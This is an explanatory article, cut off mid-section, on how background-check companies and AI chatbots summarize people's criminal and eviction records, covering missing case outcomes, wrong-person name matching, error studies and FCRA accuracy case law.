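# Accuracy duties for AI systems that summarize people's legal histories

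## What is a legal history, and how does an AI system summarize one?

A legal history is the record of a person's arrests, charges, convictions, lawsuits and evictions, and how each one ended. No single file in the United States holds all of it. Police departments, courts, state agencies, the FBI, private data companies and newspapers each keep a part, and the parts often disagree. Employers and landlords have long paid private screening companies to compile these parts into background reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal statute, sets accuracy rules for that business.

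Chatbots and AI search tools now answer the same questions for anyone who types a name, usually without the birth dates, addresses and identity numbers that screening companies collect. How far those companies' duties should extend to these tools is an open question of law and policy.

In a fictional case, prosecutors charged Daniel Reyes with theft in March 2016. The court dismissed the charge that November and sealed the record in 2021, but a news story about the arrest is still online. Another Daniel Reyes, born in the same year, has a burglary conviction from 2019. In December 2026 a landlord asks a chatbot whether Daniel Reyes has a criminal record.

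### From arrest to sealing

A criminal case usually starts with an arrest. Police log the arrest and, in most serious cases, take fingerprints and send them to the state repository, the agency that keeps the state's criminal history records. The FBI keeps an index of people with such records, so an agency in one state can find a file in another. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring a charge. If the prosecutor does, a court opens a case file with a docket, a running list of filings and hearings.

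The outcome of a case is called its disposition. The federal definition, in *§ 20.3 Definitions* on eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), includes dismissals, guilty pleas, mistrials, pardons and deferred dispositions as well as verdicts of "guilty" or "not guilty". It also includes a police decision not to refer a matter to a prosecutor and a prosecutor's decision not to proceed, so an arrest can have a disposition even if nobody filed a charge.

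Some records are later sealed or expunged. Sealing closes a record to the public, and expungement erases it, though states use the two words in different ways. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, found that 48 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies for one or both. The states that keep count sealed nearly 1.2 million records in 2022 and expunged more than 414,000. Those orders changed the official files but not the copies other people had already made.

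| Step | Who records it | The first Daniel Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Police; state repository and FBI, by fingerprint; sometimes a newspaper | Arrest for theft, with a news story |
| Charge | Prosecutor and court | Theft, March 2016 |
| Disposition | Court, which reports it to the repository | Dismissal, November 2016 |
| Sealing | Court and repository | Sealed in 2021; the news story stays online |

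### Who keeps the records

The state repository is meant to be the fullest source. Local police files tend to stop at the arrest because police departments generally have no way to track what courts and other agencies elsewhere do with a case. The official commentary on the federal rules, also on eCFR, calls complete local histories impractical and assigns them to the repository. eCFR's *§ 20.21 Preparation and submission of a Criminal History Record Information Plan* requires any arrest record that a repository will release to show any in-state disposition within 90 days. For records that go to the FBI's fingerprint system, FindLaw's *§ 28.20.37 Responsibility for accuracy, completeness, currency, and integrity* gives agencies 120 days to send the disposition.

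State criminal history files often don't show how an arrest ended. State repositories held files on 116.4 million subjects at the end of 2022, according to Goggins and DeBacco, a total that includes dead people and counts some living people in more than one state. On average, 73% of the arrests in those files had a final disposition, and only 65% of arrests from the previous five years did. Iowa reported 98% and Mississippi 17%. These figures probably overstate how complete the records are, because thirty states count an arrest as finished once they can attach any final disposition to it, even though the arrest may have led to several charges.

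Some of the missing outcomes exist but have not reached the right file. Twenty-seven states together had more than 4.2 million court dispositions waiting to be entered. In 22 states, at least a tenth of the dispositions received did not match any specific arrest on file. Part of the reason may be that officers in 43 states routinely release some people accused of misdemeanors with a citation and without taking fingerprints. If that happened to the first Daniel Reyes, the repository might have a dismissal with no arrest to attach it to, or nothing at all.

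Repositories use fingerprints to tell people apart. Goggins and DeBacco call identification by name, sex and date of birth unreliable, since different people can share all three. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) notes that few courts have adopted any biometric identification of defendants. A repository with prints from both arrests can separate the two men named Daniel Reyes, but someone searching court files by name and year of birth may not be able to, and may attach one man's record to the other, an error called a wrong-person match.

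Repositories are also much less open than courts. Federal rules class the first man's theft case as "nonconviction data", which covers acquittals, dismissals and arrests left without an outcome for a year when no prosecution is active. Agencies may release this data only to certain recipients, such as other criminal justice agencies or people authorized by statute or court order. They must not tell anyone not entitled to see a record whether it exists. Yet until 2021 anyone could have read about the same dismissed charge in the public court file.

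The news story came through that more open channel. eCFR's *§ 20.20 Applicability* exempts chronological police logs and records of public court proceedings from the federal rules, and police may tell the public about an offense while the case is under way. They may also confirm to a reporter that a named person was under arrest on a given date, if the information comes from those open sources. A newspaper that reported the arrest in 2016 therefore needed no access to the repository. The 90-day rule applies to agencies whose record systems had federal funding, and it does not require the newspaper to add the dismissal.

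Screening companies draw on several of these sources and keep copies of their own. First Advantage's *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports internal databases of more than 1 billion US criminal, education and work history records, and more than 200 million screens a year. For criminal checks, the company uses its own national file along with court and other public records. As a separate service, it sends fingerprints to the FBI for clients with legal authority to receive the results. Most commercial checks start from a name. PBSA, the screening industry's trade association, describes members who begin with an applicant's name, address and Social Security number and then send researchers to courthouses to read the original files. The courthouse visit matters because a stored copy doesn't include later changes to the case. A copy of the first man's case made in the summer of 2016 would show an open theft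 charge until the company checked again.

Lawsuits and evictions leave fewer records than criminal cases. When a landlord files a civil case to evict a tenant, the court opens a docket before anyone has decided whether the landlord is right. Nobody takes fingerprints, and the federal definition of criminal history information does not cover the case, so there is no repository record to check against and the court's own file is the main evidence of how the case ended. *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers*, by Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights, lists omitting what happened after an eviction filing as a recurring error in background reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says tenant reports put civil and criminal records next to credit history and often a risk score, so a landlord may see an unresolved filing and a conviction on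 the same page.

### Three ways a language model answers

Chatbots are built around language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what words come next. A chatbot's answer to the landlord's question can be quite different depending on where the model gets its material.

Model memory is what the model can state from its training alone. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights rather than storing a separate record for each person. A senator's trial described in thousands of articles leaves a strong trace in those weights, while a single local story about a theft arrest may leave almost none. A model working from memory cannot check a docket or compare dates of birth, and its memory does not cover events after its training data ends. If that data included the 2016 story, the 2021 sealing order did not remove it.

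With retrieval, software turns the landlord's question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software places passages from those pages in the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with links. For Daniel Reyes, the search may find the 2016 arrest story and a 2019 report of the burglary conviction. It will not normally find the sealed court file, the only document that shows how the theft case ended. The model has to judge from two short news items whether they concern one man or two. Retrieval gives the reader something to check and can bring in newer facts than training did, but it depends on what remains on the open web.

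The landlord might instead upload a document, such as a background report or a court printout, and ask for a summary. The answer then depends on how good the document is and how faithfully the model reads it. Models do not always read records faithfully. In the benchmark *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which uses records from a simulated version of Allentown, Pennsylvania, most current models named people whom the records did not support.

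A single reply can mix these routes, and the landlord sees one smooth paragraph whether or not it does. A chatbot with web search still has its model memory, so a sentence that no retrieved page supports may have come from there.

### Where people meet these answers

The landlord in the example uses a general chatbot, which takes questions on any subject and was not designed for background checks. Developers test such models on questions about private people. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes prompts about real private individuals, including one about a lawsuit that never happened. The models refused in the vast majority of cases and almost always rejected the invented lawsuit. The exception was the one language in the test for which little training text exists. A refusal spares Daniel Reyes a false accusation, but the landlord still has no answer and can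 easily ask another chatbot.

An AI search summary is a paragraph that appears above a search engine's list of links. The search engine writes it using pages it retrieves. The reader may have typed only a name, without asking about crime, and may never open the pages underneath, so they could easily miss that a link leads to a ten-year-old arrest story.

Professional screening products use AI on much richer material. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) notes that such systems already run criminal checks and assess eviction history for landlords. Checkr, a screening company, says its AI sorts criminal charges by type and disposition, explains unfamiliar charges in plain language and guides rental applicants through screening in a chat. It says another component decides which name variants belong to the applicant, scoring its confidence from how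 common the name is and other identity signals. This is a vendor's description of its own product, not a measurement, but it shows a practical difference between the settings. A screening product has the applicant's details to match against and can require more evidence before reporting a match for a common name like "Daniel Reyes", while the chatbot has only what the landlord typed.

### Accuracy, completeness and correction

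An accurate summary identifies the right person and states the facts correctly. If the rental applicant is the first Daniel Reyes, "Daniel Reyes was convicted of burglary in 2019" is inaccurate because it is true of someone else. "Daniel Reyes was convicted of theft in 2016" identifies the right man but reports a dismissed charge as a conviction. If the applicant is the second man, "no criminal record" is inaccurate. The chatbot cannot determine which of these mistakes it is about to make, because the landlord gave only a name.

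A complete summary of a case includes its outcome and current status. "Police arrested Daniel Reyes for theft in 2016" is true, but it leaves out that the charge was dismissed, and most landlords would take it as a reason to worry. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), recounts that in the 1960s people objected to credit files that noted a lawsuit for nonpayment but left out how it ended. The duty of completeness is harder to apply to Reyes because his charge was sealed. Adding the dismissal makes the answer fairer to him, but repeating the charge at all defeats part of the purpose of sealing it.

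Correction means that a person can find out what a system holds or says about them, challenge it, and get a decision, and that any fix reaches the people who relied on the mistake. The federal rules for state repositories have included a version of this since the 1970s. Under the rule in eCFR, people who prove their identity can review their records and challenge anything inaccurate or incomplete, with an administrative appeal if the agency refuses to make the change. An agency that corrects a record must notify the criminal justice agencies that received it and tell the person, on request, which other agencies received it. The first Daniel Reyes could use that procedure to fix an error in his repository file, but the fix would not change the news story, and he may never learn what the chatbot told the landlord.

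## How often are background checks wrong, and why?

Nobody has measured the overall error rate of American background checks. *Broken Records* (Yu and Dietrich, 2012), a report for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, explained that researchers could not collect the data because screening companies needed no license and no one kept a full list of them. The most detailed evidence comes from a small New Jersey study that compared private reports with the state's own files, person by person.

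### The New Jersey comparison

Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, studied 101 New Jersey residents who had faced at least one criminal charge and were referred by legal aid organizations. They interviewed the participants about their records and collected three versions of each person's criminal history. The first was the official state report, which is based on fingerprints. The second came from a regulated screening company of the kind employers and landlords use. The third came from a people-search site, which sells public-records lookups and operates outside the FCRA.

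A charge counted as a false positive if it appeared in a private report but not in the state file, and as a false negative if it appeared in the state file but not in the private report. Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions* gives the counts of individual charges.

| | Regulated company | People-search site |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
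| People with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missed, out of 1,323 | 672 (50.8%) | 1,065 (80.5%) |
| Reported charges absent from the state file | 472 | 715 |
| Those charges as a share of all charges reported | 42% | 73.5% |

The regulated company reported 651 of the official charges and 472 others, so 42% of the charges it reported were false positives. Its reports contained false positives for more people than the people-search site's did, but fewer per affected person, about eight compared with fourteen. Both sources missed more charges than they falsely reported. The private sources found no charges for 24 of the 101 participants.

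Lageson told The Appeal, while the paper was still under revision, that the extra charges included 113 for weapons offenses and 14 for murder or manslaughter (*Background Check Industry Profits Off ‘Digital Punishment,’ Despite Flawed Data*). All three sources agreed on a person's history only 8% of the time.

These figures do not give an error rate for job applicants in general. Everyone in the sample had a record, with an average of 13 official charges each, and most applicants have no such history for a company to miss. For the same reason, the study could not show how often a check attributes a record to someone who has never had one. The researchers tested only one regulated company and one people-search site, so the gap between the two columns may reflect other differences between those businesses as much as regulation. New Jersey's official records are also more complete than average,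 with dispositions listed for 91% of arrests compared with 73% nationally, according to Goggins and DeBacco.

Even there, the state file is an imperfect standard for judging accuracy. In *Technical Advances in Background Checking and the Impact on Work Opportunities*, Lageson described 98 participants from the same research project. Fifteen had at least one entry marked "dispo unavailable", and 13 had an arrest still marked as pending in court, often after more than ten years. One man had received two municipal tickets in 2009 for drinking and smoking in public, but the state report omitted them because police had not fingerprinted him. If a private company had correctly reported those tickets, a comparison with the state file would still have counted them as false positives.

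Some false negatives may not be mistakes either. The FCRA keeps certain old arrests off regulated reports, so the company may have lawfully omitted some charges. The state also had a backlog of nearly 50,000 unprocessed expungement orders, according to Rutgers University–Newark's *Criminal Justice Professor Gets Law Degree to Fight 'Digital Punishment'*. Official files could therefore still show charges that a court had ordered erased. These problems with the comparison make the exact percentages uncertain, but they do not explain the worst cases, which the researchers traced to other people's records.

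### Matching on names, aliases and birth dates

In Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, Stewart says that companies link records by names, aliases and birth dates and "end up lumping people together who are not the same person." Companies often can't match records by Social Security number, because many courts withhold those numbers from the records they release. Their software uses the name and birth date instead, and applies a rule for how close a match has to be.

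Searching by alias can pull in other people's charges. One participant's state report listed two drug felonies, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated check added 78 more charges, including convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. He appears to be the man whose case Stewart described to Maryland Today. That man had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a long record, whose charges were then attributed to him for decades.

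A looser matching rule misses fewer records but produces more false matches. If a clerk swaps two digits in a birth date, software that requires an exact match will miss the record, while software that accepts near matches will find it along with the records of strangers born on nearby dates. A company can therefore miss half of a group's real charges and still attribute to them hundreds that belong to other people.

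Screening companies do not always use the identifying details they have. ChoicePoint, a large screening company that later became part of LexisNexis, wrongly attributed an Illinois woman's criminal record to Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who had the same name and birth date. Yu and Dietrich report that ChoicePoint had Taylor's address and Social Security number, but this product was designed for instant results and did not check them. A company representative testified that a search of the court files would have distinguished the two women. ChoicePoint also acknowledged that its next report on Taylor would contain the same mistake.

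In another case, the screening company InfoTrack had an applicant's birth date but still reported records of people born on other dates. Samuel M. Jackson, born in 1983, received a report with a 1987 rape conviction that belonged to Samuel L. Jackson, who was 58 and in prison in Virginia. InfoTrack denied wrongdoing and settled for $35,000.

### How much does a birth date help?

Suppose 2,000 other adults share an applicant's name, and their births are spread evenly over 50 years. That is a fairly common name. Yu and Dietrich cite estimates of 1,557 people called Catherine Taylor and 45,198 called John Smith. Of the 2,000, 40 would have been born in the same year as the applicant. Fifty years contain about 18,262 days, so the expected number who share the applicant's full birth date is 2,000 ÷ 18,262, or about 0.11.

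Lageson cites an estimate that 532,699 New Jersey residents have a felony conviction, about 8% of the 6.7 million adults the 2010 census counted in the state. Yu and Dietrich give an estimate that nearly one in four adults nationwide has a criminal record of some kind, including arrests.

| What the search compares | Other people who match | With a felony conviction (8%) | With any criminal record (25%) |
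|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2,000 | 160 | 500 |
| Name and birth year | 40 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Name and full birth date | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The risk of error in the last row is higher among searches that find a conviction. Suppose 1,000 applicants have names this common and 8% of them, too, have felony convictions. A complete search by name and full birth date would find those 80 applicants and about 9 strangers with convictions, so roughly one match in ten would be the wrong person. If the search used only the birth year, it would find the same 80 applicants and 3,200 strangers.

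Real names are not spread so evenly. Parents' tastes change, so people with the same first name tend to be close in age, and shared birth dates are more common than the table implies. Convictions are more common among men, which raises the figures for Daniel and lowers them for Catherine. Accurso notes a CFPB warning that name-only matching is riskier for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because those groups have fewer distinct surnames.

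A background check can match the wrong person even when it uses a full birth date and part of a Social Security number. One of Lageson and Stewart's participants lost a job over another man's conviction for assaulting a police officer. The two shared a name, a birthday and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. Such a coincidence is unlikely in any one search, but one large company runs more than 200 million screens a year. The landlord who asks a chatbot about "Daniel Reyes" supplies only a name, so that search falls in the table's top row.

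### Cases with no ending

A missing disposition can make a finished case look open. Another of Lageson and Stewart's participants crashed into a police car outside a pharmacy in 2010. A judge dismissed the attempted murder charge that followed, but her regulated background check still listed two counts of attempted murder. The people-search site listed 20 felony convictions for her.

Case outcomes often go missing between the court and the criminal records repository. Virginia State Police's *Central Criminal Records Exchange Progress on Unapplied Criminal History Information* (2024) describes one state's system, which adds an outcome to a person's file automatically only if software finds no errors in the outcome and the file already holds a matching arrest with fingerprints.

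Some states fall far below the national average. In the survey by Goggins and DeBacco, Massachusetts had dispositions for 23% of its arrests and Louisiana for 27%. For arrests in the previous five years, Mississippi's figure was 6%, and only 15 states and the District of Columbia reached 80%. The national average has risen slowly, from 69% at the end of 2020 in the previous survey, which the trade association CDIA publicized, to 73% two years later, though Goggins and DeBacco advise caution in comparing surveys.

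The usual figure for FBI files is much older, and the share may have changed since. The National Employment Law Project's *Faulty FBI Background Checks for Employment* (2015) repeats the group's 2013 finding that nearly half of the files lacked the outcome of a case. The FBI (2015) told two senators in a letter that its audits of the states did not measure how many records lacked an outcome. Goggins and DeBacco still describe the FBI's copies of state records as sometimes less complete than the originals, because states do not report everything.

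Staff can find many missing arrest outcomes if someone pays for the search. Federal law requires the FBI to look for them when a person tries to buy a gun. According to the FBI's letter, 2.8 million gun checks needed research in 2014, and staff found the necessary information within three business days for 2.6 million of them. The FBI argued that job checks would be harder. One disqualifying fact is enough to stop a gun sale, but each job has its own rules, so staff would have to research every arrest with no recorded outcome. Job checks that usually took less than two hours would take longer and probably cost more.

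The outcomes of some cases are probably lost for good. A participant whom Lageson calls George requested his state report in late 2017, and it listed a burglary arrest from August 1981 as "pending court". He did not remember the arrest, and neither the Newark police nor the county court had any record of it. He gave up trying to expunge an unrelated conviction rather than challenge the entry.

### Old copies and double entries

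Screening companies once sent people to courthouses to read files. By 2012, Yu and Dietrich write, companies much more commonly bought court data in bulk and searched their own copy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Broken Records Redux* (2019) reports that companies also used software to copy records from websites, and sold many reports with little or no human review. The data often lacked personal identifiers, which makes it more likely that a record will be matched to the wrong person.

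A bulk copy of criminal records stays current only if the company that bought it keeps loading updates. North Carolina sold its criminal records for $5,105 and charged $370 a month for daily updates. State officials told the Associated Press that some companies refused to pay the monthly fee and others paid but never ran the updates. The state revoked the licenses of eight companies for spreading bad information or failing to download updates.

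Background checks can include expunged cases even when the company has access to updated court records. Herbert VanStephens, who had a conditional offer to manage a store, said in a lawsuit that ChoicePoint reported his theft case nearly seven months after the Cook County court in Illinois had expunged it. The company was receiving new data from the county every week. In 2011, a Salt Lake City newspaper looked up 30 people with expunged records in LexisNexis and found that five still had criminal records there. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but few other checks have tested the problem directly.

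Some rules meant to protect people may make record matching less accurate. According to Yu and Dietrich, companies in Arizona that bought records with exact birth dates and other identifiers had to accept audits and correct sealed records within two days. Companies could avoid both duties by buying records without identifiers, but those records make it harder to tell two people apart.

Bulk data can also lead to double entries. One case may reach a company through both a court feed and a state database, with slightly different wording or numbering. If the software does not match the two entries, the report lists both. A report by Inflection Risk Solutions listed two violent felonies for Sarah Taylor, who had one conviction from an incident at Minneapolis City Hall. Her husband, convicted of the same charge, also appeared as a violent felon, although his plea deal would reduce the offense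 to a misdemeanor after probation. The Appeal reports that the company later agreed to pay $4 million to nearly 40,000 people to settle a class action over inaccurate reports.

Checking records at the courthouse avoids relying on an outdated copy, but only if someone actually goes there. *Broken Records* describes a case in which a college's request passed through two screening companies to a subcontractor, who either telephoned the court or handed the job to someone else. She testified that she had at one time handled 50 to 100 names a day. No one at the company that hired her checked the criminal information she sent back.

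### What low dispute rates can show

Defenders of private screening say the government's files are no better. Roll Call's *FBI Database Is Anything but a Gold Standard for Employment Screening* (2014), a commentary, points to the missing dispositions and notes that the FCRA binds professional screeners but doesn't protect applicants when an employer searches FBI records directly. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, has also warned employers about relying on FBI checks. This is a fair reason not to replace every private check with a fingerprint search, since a courthouse may have a record of a dismissal that never reached the repository. But it does little to excuse wrong-person matches, which fingerprints largely prevent.

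The low rate of disputes, another defense of these reports, does not show that most of them are right. In 2014, perhaps half of the FBI's files had a known defect, the lack of an outcome. The bureau ran 30.2 million checks that year for jobs, licenses and other purposes outside criminal justice. It received 980 requests to correct a record, or about one for every 31,000 checks, and changed roughly 500 records as a result.

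The FBI received few correction requests between 2010 and 2014, partly because many of the people checked have no FBI file and some complain to a state agency instead. But those reasons don't fully explain the low number. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, estimated that incomplete FBI data hurt the job prospects of 600,000 workers a year. In the busiest year of that period, the FBI received 1,649 correction requests, fewer than one for every 300 of those workers. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the requests would cover only a small fraction of the people affected.

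Some people never learn that a private report about them contains an error, and those who do have several reasons not to dispute it. Employers must give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them, but Yu and Dietrich found that many did not. Applicants who did get a copy often had about five business days to respond, while advocates said a correction took at least two weeks on average. Several advocates had never seen anyone get the job after fixing the report. And a person whose sealed case appears in a report can object only that the employer should not have seen it, since the case did happen.

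False negatives rarely show up in disputes, because few people complain that a report left out one of their charges. In New Jersey, such omissions were the most common error, affecting nine in ten participants. Disputes can also overstate error, since people sometimes contest correct entries, and about half of the requests to the FBI led to no change. To measure accuracy, an auditor would have to draw reports at random, including those that show no record, and compare each with the court files.

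## What do "reasonable procedures" require of a background-check company?

The FCRA's accuracy clause, section 1681e(b) in the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, requires a consumer reporting agency that prepares a report to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy of the information" about the person concerned. The FCRA does not make every mistake in a background report illegal. It uses the term "consumer reporting agency" for businesses that assemble or evaluate information on people to supply reports about them, including screening companies and credit bureaus.

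Congress has not changed that wording since 1970. The clause lists no procedures, so it does not specify how many personal details must match before a company may attach a conviction to someone, or when the company must read the court file. Judges and juries have worked out most of the answers in lawsuits.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Suppose a screening company tells the landlord that the first Daniel Reyes was convicted of burglary, when the conviction belongs to his namesake, and the landlord turns him down. To recover damages for negligence, Reyes would have to prove that the report was inaccurate, that the company's procedures were unreasonable, that those procedures caused the error, and that the error harmed him. If the landlord had already rejected him because his income was too low, Reyes could not recover damages for losing the apartment.

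Inaccuracy can be hard to prove. In *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that a report breaches the accuracy standard only if it gets a fact wrong or would probably mislead a reasonable landlord or employer who ordered it. First Advantage had correctly reported that a registered sex offender in Pennsylvania had the same first and last name as the plaintiff, and the court found no violation. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) noted that the court chose the stricter of two tests of inaccuracy and still approved the reporting of unmatched records, which a company passes on without deciding whether they belong to the applicant. By that reasoning, "Daniel Reyes has a burglary conviction" would be inaccurate if the applicant were a different Daniel Reyes, but "Someone named Daniel Reyes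 has a burglary conviction, and we have not confirmed that he is the applicant" might not be.

The money at stake depends on how badly the company behaved.

| | Negligent violation | Willful violation |
|---|---|---|
| The company's fault | It did not take reasonable care | It knew it was breaking the law, or ran an unjustifiably high risk that was known or obvious |
| Compensation | Actual damages, such as lost wages and distress | Actual damages, or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 |
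| Punitive damages | No | Possible |
| Costs and attorney's fees | Yes | Yes |

Congress set a fixed range of statutory damages for people who would struggle to put a figure on their loss. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) describes these damages as one of two options a person has after a willful violation. The sums are small for one plaintiff but can become very large in a class action, where thousands of people sue together.

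### Weighing harm against cost

To judge whether a procedure was reasonable, courts weigh the harm an error is likely to cause against the burden of preventing it. The leading case on court records is *Greg and Mary Henson v. CSC Credit Services* (Kanne, 1994), decided by the Seventh Circuit appeals court. According to the ruling, an Indiana credit union sued Jeff Henson over an unpaid car loan and also named his brother Greg, in case he claimed an interest in the car. The state court ordered only Jeff to pay, but a clerk listed both brothers as owing $4,075.54 in the judgment docket, an index of who owes what. Two credit bureaus, CSC and Trans Union, copied the debt into Greg's credit report.

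The bureaus argued that their reports were accurate because the docket did show a judgment against Greg. The appeals court disagreed, since under Indiana law the docket entry was only a note of the judgment and no judge had ordered Greg to pay anything. But the court held that an agency is not liable for repeating a mistake in a judgment docket unless the consumer has warned the agency that the information may be wrong. It reasoned that checking every docket entry against the underlying case would raise the price of reports for everyone to catch a rare mistake, and that Greg was better placed than the bureaus to notice an error about his own lawsuit.

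Once a person complains, the agency can check one record instead of thousands. Kanne wrote that whether it must then look beyond the docket depends partly on whether it knows or should know that the source is unreliable, and partly on how the cost of verification compares with the possible harm to the consumer. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the Hensons' accuracy claim but, without awarding damages, sent their claim about Trans Union's response back to the trial court.

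*Henson* gives companies limited protection because the bureaus in that case had faithfully copied a mistake in the court's own records. When a company matches a record to the wrong person, the court's record is usually correct and the mistake is the company's. The reasoning also applies poorly to a company that searches an outdated bulk copy instead of the court's current docket.

### The two David Smiths

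David Alan Smith applied to Great Lakes Wine and Spirits after it bought the company he worked for, and it offered him a job on condition that he pass a background check. *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions*, a case summary by EPIC, which supported Smith in court, says that he gave Great Lakes his full name, but Great Lakes sent LexisNexis only his first and last names, birth date and Social Security number. The LexisNexis search form had a space for a middle name but did not require one.

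LexisNexis's report included Florida fraud convictions that belonged to David Oscar Smith, who had the same birth date as the applicant. The company had also obtained a credit report for "David A. Smith", but nobody looked into why the middle initial did not match. Great Lakes withdrew the applicant's job offer. He disputed the report, LexisNexis corrected it, and he started work about six weeks late. He told the jury that a local store owner jokingly called him his "favorite felon" and that he had been ashamed to borrow money from relatives.

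FordHarrison's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Jury Award Of Compensatory Damages Against CRA* (2016), a law firm's account of the appeal, reports that about 125,000 people in the United States are named David Smith. If their births were spread evenly over 50 years, nearly seven would share each birth date. At the 8% felony rate estimated for New Jersey adults, searches by name and full birth date would turn up, on average, about one other person with a felony conviction for every two David Smiths searched. The same search would be very reliable for a rare name. A matching rule that is reasonable for most applicants can therefore work poorly for people with the most common names.

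The jury awarded Smith $75,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. In September 2016, the Sixth Circuit upheld the compensation. It said the jurors could reasonably have concluded that a careful company would ask for more information when it saw such a common name, and that LexisNexis could have compared the credit report with the criminal record. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Reverses Punitive Award in FCRA Case* notes that the judges called negligence a "close call" because LexisNexis had offered evidence that 99.8% of its reports were accurate.

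That figure matches the company's 0.2% dispute rate, as reported by FordHarrison, but counting disputes misses errors that nobody reports. The court still treated the low rate as a sign that the procedures were "generally reliable". It also noted that LexisNexis had corrected the report promptly and that Smith had no evidence of similar complaints by others. *David Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solution* (Rogers, 2016) reversed the finding of willfulness, which also eliminated the punitive damages.

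LexisNexis argued that it met industry standards, and that its sources disagreed about names so often that checking every discrepancy would be unreasonable. The trial judge answered that a company cannot excuse inaction by saying it has too many discrepancies. The judge also rejected the company's view that Smith needed specific evidence, such as an analysis of business costs, to show that a better procedure was reasonable. Plaintiffs seldom have access to a company's accounts, so the opposite ruling would have made the accuracy clause much harder to enforce.

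### The same mistake twice

Richard Alexander Williams lost two job offers in just over a year because of records belonging to another man, Ricky Williams. His case is the fullest public account of how a large screening company matched records. Carnes (2020) wrote the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Richard Alexander Williams v. First Advantage Background Services Corporation*.

First Advantage normally required two matching identifiers, such as a name and a birth date, before it attached a criminal record to an applicant. The names only had to be a "reasonable match". A record for Dan Kowalski could go into a report on Daniel Atreus Kowalski if the birth dates matched, though a conflicting middle name would rule it out. For common names, the company's written policy required a third identifier. An employee who could not find one was supposed to note that and get a supervisor's permission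 before releasing the report.

In February 2012, the rental chain Rent-A-Center ordered a report on Williams. The report listed two cocaine charges against a different man, Ricky Williams, in Palm Beach County. The background-check company had matched the records by name and birth date alone and had not followed its common-name policy. Williams sent in his driver's license, which listed his height as five feet ten. The background-check company then ordered the court papers, saw that Ricky Williams was six feet two, and removed the charges. Rent-A-Center did not renew its job offer.

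In April 2013, the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie ordered another report on Williams, which listed Ricky Williams's 2004 convictions for burglary and for aggravated battery on a pregnant woman. First Advantage had kept the cocaine charges out because its system could block individual records that someone had successfully disputed. But it could not block the rest of Ricky Williams's record, and the employees who prepared the new report could not see the earlier dispute. One of them had looked at a corrections website showing that Ricky Williams was six feet two and in jail in Broward County, about 300 miles from the job. By the time First Advantage corrected the report, Winn-Dixie had filled the position. It hired Williams about six months later.

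At trial, an expert for Williams testified that after the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian confuse two people, they flag the identifiers that caused the confusion, so that one person's information stays out of the other's file. He admitted that he knew of no other screening company with such a system, and that there was no fixed rule on how many identifiers must match. An expert for First Advantage replied that criminal records usually carry only a name and birth date, whereas credit bureaus also have addresses, account numbers and Social Security numbers. He knew of no screening company that required more than two matching identifiers.

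This point about what the records contain is fair, but it does little to explain the second report, because First Advantage already had Williams's driver's license and the result of the first dispute. Its vice president of operations agreed that anyone with that information would have known, with certainty or virtual certainty, that the two men were different people. He also called the third-identifier rule "kind of aspirational".

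The jury found a willful violation and awarded $250,000 in compensation and $3.3 million in punitive damages, about 13 times the compensation. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the compensation and the finding of willfulness but cut the punitive damages to $1 million on constitutional grounds, because the Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation come close to the limit.

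*Smith* and *Williams* involved much the same business, since First Advantage bought LexisNexis Screening Solutions in February 2013. The first report on Williams came from LexisNexis. The outcomes differed partly because the Sixth Circuit saw a single error in *Smith*, while First Advantage confused the same two men twice. First Advantage also had a written policy showing it knew that two identifiers were not enough for a common name. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that adopts a careful rule and ignores it looks worse in court than one that never wrote the rule down. But a company without a written rule may still have to pay for negligence, as LexisNexis did.

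In both cases, the appeals court decided only that a reasonable jury could have found against the company on the evidence. Another jury might decide differently on similar facts, so neither ruling requires every company to use three identifiers.

### What would a better check be worth?

The evidence in *Williams* allows a rough comparison of harm and cost. According to Carnes, the company prepared 3,554,163 reports containing public records between 2010 and 2013, and made 13,392 corrections after people showed that a record belonged to someone else. That is about one correction for every 265 reports. Suppose each error costs an applicant six weeks' pay at $750 a week, or $4,500. The expected harm is then $4,500 ÷ 265, or about $17 per report.

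First Advantage charged $11 to $12 for each report. On these assumptions, a procedure that prevented half the errors would be worth $8.50 per report to the people described in the reports. The company could reduce the cost by limiting the extra work to common names. The true harm is probably larger, since the count includes only errors that people noticed and disputed. But some errors don't cause anyone to lose a job. Courts do not usually do this calculation, and no judge did it for Williams.

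Weighing the cost of a check against the errors it would prevent also helps to explain *Henson*. Clerks rarely enter a judgment against the wrong person, so checking every docket entry would prevent few errors for its cost, whereas asking for a middle name costs almost nothing.

### Who can bring a case

A person whose report contains an unlawful error may still be unable to sue over it in federal court. The Constitution limits those courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in a 2021 case about name matching.

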